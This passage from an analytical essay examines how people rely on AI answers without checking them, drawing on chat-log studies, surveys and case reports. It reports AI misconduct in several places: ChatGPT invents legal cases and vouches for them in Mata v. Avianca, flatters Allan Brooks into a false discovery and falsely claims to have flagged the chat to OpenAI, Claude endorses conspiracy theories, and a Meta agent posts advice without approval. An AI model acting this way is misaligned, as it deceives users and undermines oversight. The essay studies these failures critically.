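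A correct proof may also be of little interest or repeat a known result, so mathematicians still have to decide whether a theorem is worth having.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. The collection includes a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is used to study prime numbers, and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

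A day later, mathematicians had barely begun to examine the collection, so its error rate is unknown. If a result has a Lean proof, they can start by checking that the formal statement matches the claim. Otherwise, they must check the argument itself. If 300 manuscripts had no formal proof and each took a specialist a week, checking them would take one person about six years. Mathematics could then face the same shortage of reviewers as the software company that He and colleagues describe.

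Even hundreds of formally verified manuscripts will not be a safe guide to the soundness of the rest, because the two groups are not divided at random. A model may fail to produce a Lean proof because the subject has few formal definitions to build on, but it may also fail because its argument is wrong. The unverified group could therefore contain more errors than the verified group did before verification.

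The manuscripts could also support a better test of calibration than most records allow. Before checking an unverified proof, mathematicians could write down how likely they think it is to be correct. Only some of them would first see the model's verified results. Comparing their estimates with the verdicts would show whether either group's confidence was justified, and whether seeing the model succeed on checked work made people trust its unchecked work too much.

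### What people believed

The story of Bun includes a little evidence of people changing their minds in line with the results. Sumner writes that he did not at first expect the port to work. As more tests passed, he went from thinking the idea was worth trying to deciding to merge the result. He still wasn't confident enough to release it, so he put it through further tests and security reviews. Kelley, who disliked much about the project, also changed his mind, admitting that he had not thought the technology was ready for it.

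This is how tool use is supposed to affect trust, but Sumner was recalling his earlier doubts after a success, and he had not recorded them as probabilities. People are also less likely to write about a port they abandon after a week.

Software records also cannot show whether reviewers' trust was justified. At the company He and colleagues studied, the record looks the same whether a reviewer approved a change without comment because they knew from experience that such changes were safe or because they were too busy to read it. The company could have learned more by asking reviewers how sure they were about a random sample of changes, then having someone else examine those changes thoroughly.

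Even prompt feedback may leave a false impression if people remember it selectively. Glyph (2025), in *The Futzing Fraction*, argues that programmers remember the time AI saved them four hours and forget the many times it wasted ten minutes. The essay offers a formula for whether AI is worth using:

FF = (W + I + C + E) / (P × H).

W is the time it takes to write a request, I is the time the AI takes to answer, C is the time it takes to check the answer, and E is the cost of the AI converted to time. P is the chance that an answer is good enough, and H is how long a person would take without AI. If the result is greater than 1, using AI takes more time than it saves.

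Suppose a task takes 45 minutes by hand. Each attempt with AI takes 5 minutes to write, 1 to run and 5 to check, or 11 in total, and the AI costs almost nothing to use. AI then saves time only if the programmer needs four attempts or fewer on average. If she remembers needing two attempts but usually needs five, she will expect to save 23 minutes but will lose 10.

Glyph offers no data on how often people make this mistake, but the mistake could help explain why the developers in METR's first trial misjudged their speed. The programmer in this example has seen every failed attempt, so she needs to write down how many attempts each task takes and how long she spends checking them, rather than find a new outside check.

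## What chat logs and surveys show

Test results and reviews may record whether a chatbot's code worked, but when someone takes its advice about a marriage or a career, the conversation is often the only record. Researchers have begun to analyse large numbers of these conversations to learn how often people ask chatbots for verdicts, whether they do so more than before, and whether they realise it.

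Chat logs measure oracle use only indirectly, because a conversation shows how a person asked but seldom what she did with the answer. The programmer's conversation about her code could look the same whether or not she ran the tests, and the one about her job could look the same whether she resigned or ignored the advice.

### Asking for a verdict

Cheng and colleagues use "oracle" in its narrower sense, which covers only subjective personal questions, so believing a chatbot's answer about tax law without checking it does not count as oracle use. But they classify requests by their wording, so asking for a verdict counts even if the person then ignores it.

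They sort these requests into four oracle roles. Each has an alternative that leaves the judgement to the person.

| What the person wants | Oracle role | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| To understand themselves or someone else | Interpreter: "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer: "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
| To judge whether something is right or reasonable | Evaluator: "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | Deliberator: "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
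| To choose what to do | Decision-maker: "Make a plan for what I should do this evening." | Strategist: "What are some options for how I could spend this evening?" |
| To write something | Ghost-writer: "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor: "Here is my draft, make it warmer but still firm" |

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave each message one of the eight roles or marked it as not applicable. To test these labels, two experts labelled 219 messages themselves. Cheng and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for the agreement that guessing would produce:

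κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of messages on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, about 11% with nine labels. If they agree on 70% of messages, kappa is 0.66. The model's kappa with each expert was above 0.65, and the experts' kappa with each other was 0.67. The model therefore did about as well as a third expert, but any two judges would have labelled up to three messages in ten differently. One reason is that a message can contain several requests, and judges may disagree about which is the main one.

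### How common these requests are

Cheng and colleagues applied their labels to two public collections of conversations. WildChat covers February 2023 to May 2024 and includes many heavy users. ThoughtTrace, collected in 2026, has 2,155 conversations from 1,058 people.

In both collections, more than 90% of requests about beliefs (the first two rows of the table) were for an interpretation or a judgement. Requests about actions were more evenly divided. People asked the chatbot to decide in about 45% of requests about choosing what to do, and to work out what to say in just over half of requests for help with writing.

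These percentages exclude most chatbot use. In WildChat, an automatic filter selected 60,376 prompts with some personal or subjective element from 1.8 million English conversations, and only 18% of those prompts fitted any of the eight roles. That works out to about one prompt for every 165 conversations.

The 90% figure may also reflect how people ordinarily ask questions as much as it reflects the influence of chatbots. People who want to understand a friend's message naturally ask "Is she upset?", and few would ask anyone for a list of possible interpretations. Cheng and colleagues wrote the alternatives to match the oracle roles, and they acknowledge that people may rarely use these alternatives.

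OpenAI has data on far more people but uses broader categories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled messages from about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and mid-2025. An automatic classifier labelled 49% of messages as Asking (seeking information or advice), 40% as Doing (requesting a piece of work) and 11% as Expressing (sharing views or feelings without a request). Asking grew faster than Doing over the period studied.

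Asking and Doing do not correspond to oracle use and tool use. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reproduces the classifier's instructions, which list both rewriting an email and writing a Dockerfile as Doing. A Dockerfile tells a computer how to set up a program, so a programmer can run it and see whether it works, while a rewritten email has no such test. Asking includes both a question about the qualifying time for a marathon, which the person can check on the organiser's website, and "Should I leave my husband?", which has no answer she can look up.

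Personal advice seems to be a small part of ChatGPT use. Chatterji and colleagues classed 1.9% of messages as about relationships and personal reflection, which is still about 50 million of the roughly 2.6 billion messages people sent each day in June 2025. The true share may be higher, because the sample left out conversations that users had deleted, and these may often have been the most personal. The sample also left out users who said they were under 18.

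### Conversations that could mislead people

Cheng and colleagues looked only at what people asked, while Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) also looked at how the chatbot replied. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and the team used another version of Claude to rate the conversations.

They define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals any of this directly, so they measured the potential for it. For example, a conversation had severe potential for "reality distortion" if Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied made-up information. A conversation can have this potential without causing harm. They point out that patients depend on their doctors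 for both treatment and knowledge of their own health, which creates a similar potential even when the doctor acts well.

Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common of the three severe problems, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases and combined all three problems, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% in those about health, and below 1% in those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

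This difference between subjects fits the claim that outside checks protect people, but other explanations fit it too. Programmers ask Claude for fewer judgements about values, and the rating scheme counts people as handing over their actions only when those actions involve values. The scheme would therefore probably not have counted a programmer who accepted faulty code because it looked right.

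When Claude might have distorted a user's view of reality, it most often did so by agreeing with what the user already believed, and rarely by inventing things. In most of these conversations, the problem grew worse as users sought confirmation, received it and built on it. Chandra and colleagues' simulated users followed the same pattern. Among real users, the possible distortions were most often about people's motives. For instance, someone might ask a chatbot whether her sister is jealous of her, when the chatbot has heard only her side.

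Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations, about one in 2,100, that users had come to believe something false or had acted on it. People had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships and prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most still believed them. In another 0.018%, people had taken actions that did not seem to reflect their values, often by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

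These rates are probably too low, because the researchers could see only one conversation at a time. They couldn't detect people who followed bad advice and never mentioned it again. The ratings are also rough. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe. A program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

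### Whether people ask for verdicts more often

In WildChat, requests to interpret and requests to evaluate each grew as a share of personal questions over time, while requests for options shrank. The evidence is modest, because only the growth in requests to interpret remained statistically significant when Cheng and colleagues measured the trends against all prompts, including those that fitted no role.

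The trend was stronger in private chat histories. Fifty-two Americans uploaded their past conversations with ChatGPT or Claude to a website built for the study, which showed them an analysis and let them share only the labels. Their histories contained 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. The oracle share of their personal requests rose steadily over that period, with a correlation of 0.80 with time. The clearest increases were in requests to interpret and to decide.

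A correlation measures how closely the figures follow a straight line, not how steeply it rises, so a share that rose from 60% to 61% in equal steps would have a correlation of 1. Cheng and colleagues caution that they cannot fully separate changes in people's behavior from changes in the chatbots or in who was using them.

The donors were also an unusual group. To qualify, people had to use a chatbot regularly for personal matters and have had more than 50 conversations. Of the 932 people who began the first survey, 139 qualified, and 52 of those finished. The trend therefore describes people who already regularly asked chatbots personal questions, and it excludes anyone who tried it briefly and gave up.

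Another collection of private chat histories seems at first to show the opposite. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, recruited through a website for paid online work. Among 449 long-term users, the share of conversations that were mainly Asking fell by 10.6 percentage points between each person's first three active months and their last three. The share that were mainly Doing fell by 3.0 points, and the share that were mainly Expressing rose by 13.7.

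But people had not necessarily stopped seeking verdicts. One of the researchers read 400 of the expressive conversations and found that nearly all also contained a request for information, advice or a task. A student in Pakistan described the pressure of exams and asked whether working only near deadlines was good or bad. Someone in India described a long-distance relationship and asked whether the age gap was acceptable. Cheng and colleagues would probably label both questions as requests to evaluate. But Roy Chowdhury and Garimella give each conversation the label that fits most of its messages, so a long account of someone's troubles that ends in "What should I do?" counts as Expressing.

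Sharma and colleagues also found that the share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, in a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The share increased sharply around June 2025 but stayed below 10%. It also rose within high-risk subjects such as relationships, so a shift towards those subjects cannot explain the whole increase.

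Part of the increase could come from a change in which conversations people rate. Suppose users rate 100 conversations a month, of which 40 are complaints about simple failures and 5 have disempowerment potential. If a better model prevents 30 of the failures, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% (5 in 100) to about 7% (5 in 70), even though the number of such conversations stays the same.

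Together, these studies make it likely that people who already bring personal questions to chatbots are asking for verdicts more often. They are much weaker evidence about the general public, and weaker still about whether people follow the verdicts.

### Whether people notice

Before the 52 donors saw their results, they ranked the ways they used AI by frequency. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent use. As a group, they put asking the AI to decide in fourth place, but it was actually first. They put asking it to lay out considerations on both sides in second place, but it was second from last.

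People tended to overestimate how often they asked for help with their own reasoning. When an oracle role was among a person's three most frequent uses, that person had put it in their bottom three or left it out 48% of the time, compared with 17% for the alternative roles.

Some of the gap may come from how people understood the survey question. A person who asks "Should I take the job?" and then argues with the answer for an hour may sincerely describe this as thinking through both sides. She may also remember the few conversations that mattered better than the many quick ones. The program that counted her messages recorded only the wording of each request, and its labels were also open to dispute.

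After seeing the analysis, 51 of the 52 accepted it as accurate and 35 expressed surprise. The website showed them examples from their own messages, which gave them some basis for accepting it, but few can have checked thousands of labels. Twenty-three said they used AI more than they wanted, 25 said they used it about the right amount, and 4 wanted to use it more. When asked for one change they would make, 19 said they would rely on AI less as an oracle.

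Cheng and colleagues tried not to suggest that either kind of use was bad, describing the two as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself". But most people would rather be someone who works things out themselves, so some answers may reflect that preference more than any dissatisfaction donors already felt. Nobody followed the donors to see whether they changed their habits.

One donor wrote that they tended to let the AI decide when they were stressed or facing a big decision, and went back to working things out alone when life calmed down. If many people do this, they ask for verdicts most often when a mistake would do the most harm, a pattern that an average over thousands of messages would hide.

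### What leads people to ask for verdicts

Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 520 Americans each discussed a real decision about work or relationships in a short text chat. Some knew they were talking to an AI. Others believed their partner was another participant, but it was one of the same three AI models, presented as human and with realistic delays before its replies.

People who knew they were talking to an AI asked for a verdict in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% for those who thought they were talking to a person. The difference came mainly from requests for the other party to decide something. About 65% of the first group and 51% of the second asked for at least one verdict. People therefore also ask for verdicts when they think they are talking to a person, but they seem to do it more readily with chatbots.

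The cause is less clear, because the model playing a human may have answered differently from the one people knew was an AI. A partner who replies "Hmm, that's tough, what does your wife think?" invites fewer requests for a decision than one who replies with a list of recommendations. Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, those who had earlier described AI more warmly were also more likely to ask for a verdict. The researchers did not vary warmth, so something else, such as previous good experiences, may explain both.

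The chatbot's behaviour also seems to matter. In an earlier study, 1,015 Americans talked regularly for three weeks with a chatbot that affirmed them, contradicted them or did neither. Cheng and colleagues later analysed their 95,405 messages.

| Chatbot | Messages asking for a verdict | Correlation of that share with time |
|---|---|---|
| Affirming | 5.4% | 0.62 |
| Contradicting | 5.5% | 0.55 |
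| Balanced | 4.4% | 0.40 |

People made slightly more oracle requests to either of the biased chatbots than to the balanced one. The difference was one percentage point, or about one extra request per person, since the average participant sent 94 messages in three weeks. Only the increase over time with the affirming chatbot was statistically significant, but the three correlations are close enough that the trends may not differ.

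A chatbot that contradicted people had the same overall effect as one that affirmed them, so sycophancy cannot be the whole explanation. Both chatbots took a position, and someone who gets a firm opinion from a chatbot may learn to expect one next time. People increasingly asked the affirming chatbot for interpretations of themselves and others, and the contradicting one for judgements of right and wrong.

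Developers can make chatbots give fewer verdicts. Models gave fewer when Cheng and colleagues told them that the user wanted to work the matter out herself. When the researchers had the models predict what the user wanted, the commercial models predicted in about half of cases or more that she wanted a fast answer, while smaller, freely available models did so in at most 8% of cases.

### How people rate the answers

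Ratings show whether people liked an answer, and people usually give them before seeing any result. In Sharma and colleagues' data, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs-up ratings more often than the average conversation, as did conversations in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values received thumbs-up ratings much less often.

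One would expect this pattern if people can judge advice only after they see its results. A woman who sends her boyfriend a message that Claude wrote soon finds out how he reacts, but a man who has become convinced that his neighbours are spying on him may see nothing that contradicts that belief. However, the comparison is partly circular, because Sharma and colleagues often identified the harmful actions by the regret users expressed, and someone who has just written that she regrets following advice is unlikely to rate it highly.

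Chatterji and colleagues found that users rated Asking messages more highly than Doing messages. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the Asking category shows that people value ChatGPT "most as an advisor". The ratings are good evidence that people like the advice, but they cannot show that it was good. Users discover a faulty program much sooner than faulty career advice, so Doing messages could receive lower ratings even if the chatbot handled them better.

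People's preferences also depend on what researchers ask. Cheng and colleagues showed 200 people pairs of answers, one that gave a verdict and one from a model trained not to give verdicts. People preferred the verdict, but when asked which answer would help them develop their own interpretation, they chose the other. A company that trains its models on the first preference will tend to get models that give more verdicts, just as Wen and colleagues' models became more convincing when rewarded for approval.

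Sharma and colleagues tested one model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training, on 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not change the share of disempowering replies much. Training with this scoring model would probably neither worsen nor correct the problem on such prompts.

### Surveys of trust and checking

Researchers can use surveys to ask people whether they check an AI's answer before using it, which chat logs leave out. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of about 49,000 software developers, 46% said they distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% said they trusted it, yet 84% used such tools or planned to.

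Developers can reasonably use a tool they distrust if they test what it produces. The result is also consistent with frequent failures having lowered developers' trust, as feedback did in the laboratory, but the survey did not compare developers with otherwise similar people who get less feedback. Distrust also does not guarantee that developers check the output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of proposed changes reviewed by a person fell while developers' use of AI rose.

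*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI in office and professional work, and they described 936 real examples. People reported less critical thinking about a task when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do it, and more when they were more confident in their own.

The survey cannot establish that trust in AI makes people careless. When a task is easy, such as shortening an email, people have good reason both to trust the AI and to think little about the result. Thinking less about the output of a reliable system is also part of calibrated reliance. To find out whether people trusted the AI too much, Lee and colleagues would have had to know how often it was right. They also relied on people's own accounts of how they had used AI, and the donors' errors show that such accounts can be quite inaccurate.

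Researchers who review scientific literature can check an AI summary directly against the paper it summarises. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built a system that drafts such reviews and stops at set points until a person has looked at the draft and approved it. After a short session with the system, 22 of 63 postgraduate students, researchers and industry professionals (35%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking.

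With so few people, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere between about 24% and 47%. The result also reflects only what people said they would do. A student who says she trusts a summary might still open the paper before citing it in her thesis, and one who promises to check might not when the deadline is near.

The finding is worrying mainly because the system already required people to approve each draft. Islam and colleagues point out that this approval step protects a review only if people use it to check the draft. Someone who clicks "approve" because a summary reads well is still using the AI as an oracle, even though the log records a human check.

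A more direct test would be to plant errors in some summaries, record who opens the original papers, and count how many errors each person catches. If people who said they would trust the summaries also opened fewer papers and missed more errors, the survey answers would be useful for identifying who is likely to miss errors.

Personal decisions are harder to study, because researchers can't plant a known error in advice about whether to leave a job. They could still ask volunteers who donate their conversations what they intended to do before they consulted the chatbot, and ask again a month later what they did and whom else they consulted. Unlike her log, the programmer's answers would show whether she resigned because the chatbot's four reasons sounded right or phoned the other company's former employee first.

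## Case reports of answers that were checked too late

Case reports show what happened after someone accepted an answer, which chat logs and surveys seldom do. A court, a journalist or the person involved has gone back over the events, so the reports can show why someone believed a wrong answer, which checks were available and what exposed the error. They cannot show how often this happens, because people rarely report unnoticed errors or unchecked answers that turn out to be right. They also rarely show whether the person would have made a similar mistake without AI.

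### Invented cases in a New York court

In 2022, a passenger named Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had missed the time limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit. Judge Castel's June 2023 order, *Mata v. Avianca*, describes what happened next.

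Schwartz had practised for about 30 years, but only in state courts, and his firm's research service gave limited access to federal cases. He therefore tried ChatGPT, which he had never used before and thought was "like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue that bankruptcy paused the time limit, then asked for supporting case law, and then for more cases. He stated the conclusion he wanted in each request, and ChatGPT invented decisions that supported it.

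| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The firm files its argument, citing the invented decisions. The colleague who signs it has read it for style but has not looked up any of the cases. |
| 15 March | Avianca's lawyers reply that they cannot find most of the cases. |
| 11 and 12 April | The judge, who cannot find several of them either, orders the firm to produce copies. |
| 25 April | The firm files excerpts written by ChatGPT. |
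| 4 May | The judge orders the colleague to explain why he should not be punished. |
| 25 May | Schwartz admits that the cases came from ChatGPT. |
| 22 June | The judge imposes a penalty of $5,000. |

The invented cases looked authentic, with plausible names, docket numbers and the names of real judges. But Avianca's lawyers needed only two weeks to discover that something was wrong, and Schwartz admitted it ten weeks later.

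At some point Schwartz himself looked up one of the decisions, *Varghese*, and couldn't find it. This was a warning from an outside check, but he explained it away. He testified that he thought the decision might be unpublished or hard to get, because it had not occurred to him that ChatGPT could make up a case.

His explanation would make sense for someone who had ruled out invention altogether, because a probability of zero stays at zero however many searches fail. Suppose instead that a lawyer thinks there is a 1% chance that a case is invented, and that a search fails to find 5% of real cases and all invented ones. The lawyer should raise the chance to 17% after one failed search, and to 80% if a second, independent search also fails.

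The judge, however, found that Schwartz had become aware that the cases probably did not exist and had avoided confirming it. By then an admission would have been embarrassing, which may explain the long delay better than how convincing ChatGPT was.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, which had invented *Varghese*, whether the case was real. It replied that the case existed and was available in two commercial databases. He first presented such replies as having misled him, but later said they had confirmed his suspicions.

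Avianca's lawyers and the court spent time on cases that did not exist, though Avianca did not ask to recover its legal costs. Mata's two lawyers and their firm were jointly liable for the penalty. They also had to write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake decision. The firm bought wider access to its research service and arranged training on AI. The judge thought the lawyers were unlikely to submit fake cases again.

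### Why the filings continued

The story was widely reported, and in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) Willison recalls hoping that it would "inoculate" other lawyers, but the problem continued. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a public database, also called *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

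Vaquill AI counted 4 US entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. The monthly average rose from about 17 in 2025 to about 39 in 2026. The increase is puzzling, because anyone can look up a case and the penalties are public.

Part of the answer is that most of these people are not lawyers. People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries, or 59%, and many of them may not have heard of Schwartz or know where to look up a case.

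Some errors are also harder to check for than others. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were citations of cases that do not exist, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases, and 20% were false quotations. A lawyer can find the first kind by looking up the citation but has to read the decision to find the others.

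Lawyers also used to have good reason to trust that a cited case existed. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, told the Los Angeles Times (*How a custody fight over an old dog showed why lawyers should*, 2026) that until a few years ago, mistakes about whether a case existed were basically unheard of. A properly formatted citation was then a valid cue, in Kahneman and Klein's sense, that the case existed. AI systems reproduce the format easily, so a lawyer's experience with real citations no longer protects her from fake ones.

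A lawyer who checks AI's citations and finds no errors may stop checking. In KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), Charlotin said the problem arises because AI is "just too good — but not perfect". Suppose one citation in 200 is invented and a lawyer carefully checks ten briefs with ten citations each. She has a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong. If she then stops checking, she can expect to file five invented citations in her next hundred briefs. Jones and colleagues' students made a similar mistake when they trusted an adviser because its first four answers had been right.

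### Lawyers who are not caught

A lawyer who cites an invented case and isn't caught gets misleading feedback, because winning with an unchecked brief looks the same as winning with a sound one. The Los Angeles Times describes a custody dispute over a dog in which one lawyer cited two invented cases. The opposing firm did not notice and cited them too, including in a draft order that the judge signed. Until someone discovered the error, everyone involved had some reason to think the cases were real. Volokh guesses that thousands of such errors have escaped notice.

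The penalties may not change the lesson much. Suppose that checking a brief takes two hours, that 5% of unchecked briefs contain an invented case, and that courts catch a third of those. The median payment in Vaquill AI's count is $3,000. Even if every lawyer who was caught paid that much, the average penalty would be $50 per unchecked brief, far less than two hours of a lawyer's time is worth. In fact, only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers record a payment of more than $1.

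This leaves out damage to the lawyer's reputation and harm to clients, and some penalties are far larger. One Oregon case cost $110,204. But such disasters are rare, so a lawyer who judges by her own experience will probably see only the hours she saved.

Some lawyers repeat the error after being caught. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in which a lawyer filed a brief in June 2025 that cited 60 cases, 14 of them invented. When the judge demanded an explanation, his response and a further brief each contained another false citation. He had put the first brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. In February 2026 the judge ruled against his client without a trial, and in October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 towards the other side's costs.

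A Louisiana lawyer also used more AI instead of an outside check. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk found invented quotations in the lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented. Both lawyers learned that particular answers were wrong, but neither seems to have concluded that he should stop relying on AI to find errors.

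Answers from specialised legal software also need checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that put the hallucination rate of leading legal research tools at 17% to 33%. Lawyers sometimes fail to check even when the sources are free. Legal Cheek's *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases* (November 2026) reported a two-year ban for a lawyer whose submissions cited invented cases. The court has a free database of its decisions, and according to UA.News' *The ECHR has barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants*, the court said that even a cursory search there would have exposed many of the errors.

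Lack of help may matter more. An analysis of 114 cases involving lawyers, published by Stanford CIS, found that half of the firms were solo practices and another 39.5% had 25 or fewer lawyers. Such lawyers may have nobody to check their work. But small firms may also file a large share of all court papers, so these figures may not mean that their lawyers are more careless.

### Whether growing use explains the count

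More lawyers using AI would produce more cases even if each was as careful as before. The number of entries in a year is roughly

N = F × e × d,

where F is the number of filings prepared with AI, e is the share that reach the court with an invented or false citation, and d is the share of those that a court notices and the database records.

US entries involving lawyers grew about 15-fold from 2024 to 2025. If F tripled, e × d must have grown fivefold. Lawyers may have become less careful, which would raise e. But judges and opponents have also learned to look for invented cases, which would raise d. The Straits Times describes the database as crowd-sourced, so d may also have risen because people reported more cases as the database became better known. If d rose tenfold, the count would have grown 15-fold even if e had halved.

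The database therefore cannot show whether lawyers are becoming more careful, and it leaves out those who began checking citations after reading about Schwartz. Courts could find out by checking every citation in a random sample of filings from each year. This would measure how common the errors are, including those nobody noticed at the time.

KIOS reports that some courts now require lawyers to label work done with AI. The labels may help a judge decide which filings to look at first, but someone still has to check them, and the labels will help less as AI becomes part of most legal software. It would be more useful to require lawyers to link each citation to the decision in an official database, because a lawyer would have to find the case to comply, though she could still misrepresent what it says.

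### A false mathematical discovery

A lawyer's opponent has a reason to look for errors in her brief, but someone who develops a theory in private with a chatbot has no opponent and may have to find his own way to check it.

Allan Brooks, a Canadian, had used ChatGPT for years and thought of it as an enhanced search engine, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times report. In May 2025, a conversation about mathematics led to a supposed discovery, which ChatGPT called "chronoarithmics" and said could have valuable applications. Nolan (2025), in *“AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户*, an article in Fortune's Chinese edition, reports that the exchange ran to about a million words over 300 hours and that Brooks came to believe the world's technological infrastructure was in danger.

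Futurism reports that Brooks asked ChatGPT for an honest opinion more than 50 times, and that when he asked whether he sounded crazy, it replied, "Not even remotely crazy." Asking again in the same conversation added little, because whatever made the first answer wrong was likely to affect the later ones. The exchange resembles the spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulated.

ChatGPT also gave Brooks the impression that others were checking. Nolan reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the transcript and found that ChatGPT had falsely told Brooks several times that it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI.

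The belief lasted about three weeks and ended with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Brooks then confronted ChatGPT, which replied that none of it was real, according to Michigan Public (2026).

Brooks was still relying on a chatbot's opinion when he consulted Gemini, so it was only partly an outside check. Gemini probably helped because it started without the long conversation, so earlier praise could not influence its answer. A new conversation with ChatGPT might have worked too, and Gemini might not have helped after weeks of discussing the theory. One case cannot show whether the different model or the fresh conversation made the difference. Brooks was also lucky that the second opinion was right, because two chatbots can make the same error.

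A mathematician could have examined the theory, and any practical claim could have been tested directly, with a result that didn't depend on the chatbot's enthusiasm. For example, if someone says that a formula breaks a type of encryption, a stranger can encrypt a short message and see whether the formula recovers it.

Most of the harm fell on Brooks, who told Michigan Public that the episode had severely damaged his mental health. He later went to the press to warn others. Another user, who still believed that he had to rescue his own chatbot, recognised himself in the Times report, which gave him a check that his own conversation had not provided.

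*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks is now suing OpenAI. The lawsuit may have affected his memory of what he believed, but the transcript records what he and ChatGPT wrote at the time. He says he had no history of mental health problems. This makes it less likely that he would have developed such a belief without ChatGPT, but he still might have, since people convinced themselves of false discoveries long before chatbots existed.

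The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy cannot easily explain the case either, because Brooks's conversation began on 6 May, after the withdrawal had started.

### A missing half of the data

Workplaces often have records that people can use to check an AI system's answer, but someone has to think to check. In *Make no assumptions*, Will Larson, who manages software engineers, describes asking an AI agent to analyse trends in his company's software incidents (failures and other problems). The agent used data from the tool where the company records incidents. The result surprised Larson because he had expected more incidents related to data.

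He compared the tool's list with discussions of incidents in Slack, the company's messaging system. The analysis had included only incidents correctly tagged with a team when the alert went off, which left out about half of the relevant ones. He had the agent add the missing tags, and the results then made more sense.

Missing half the records need not distort the conclusion if the same proportion of each kind is missing. Suppose a company has 100 incidents, of which 40 concern data. If half of each kind lack tags, data incidents still make up 40% of the tagged ones. But if only 10 of the data incidents have tags, compared with 40 of the others, their share falls to 20%. A manager might then move engineers away from the team that most needs them. Larson writes that he could easily have started a project to solve a problem that did not exist.

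He lost only the time it took to find the mistake, because he checked the answer before anyone acted on it. But he checked because the answer surprised him. If leaving out those incidents had supported what he already thought, he would have had less reason to open Slack. People who check only surprising answers will catch errors that contradict their beliefs but miss errors that confirm them, so they may become more confident in those beliefs.

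AI may not have caused the error. An analyst who ran the same search by hand would have got the same incomplete list, though she might have noticed the blank fields while reading it. Larson worries that AI produces more of this flawed reasoning in a polished form, and that colleagues then build on it. He asks people who produce work with AI to review it themselves before passing it on.

### Advice that exposed data at Meta

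At Meta in 2026, an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The Information, which saw an internal incident report, says the agent posted its advice on the forum without approval, so the engineer had no chance to check it first.

An employee then acted on the advice, which was wrong. This let people at Meta see company and user data they had no permission to see. The exposure lasted almost two hours according to *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), a Verge article in the AI Incident Database, and more than two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and reviewed its security. The company confirmed the incident but said no user data had been mishandled.

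Headlines called the agent "rogue" because it had posted without permission, but data was exposed only after a person followed the post's advice. That person may have trusted the advice because it appeared where colleagues normally answer questions, although the published accounts do not establish this. Colleagues also give bad advice, so the case cannot show that a forum without AI would have been safer.

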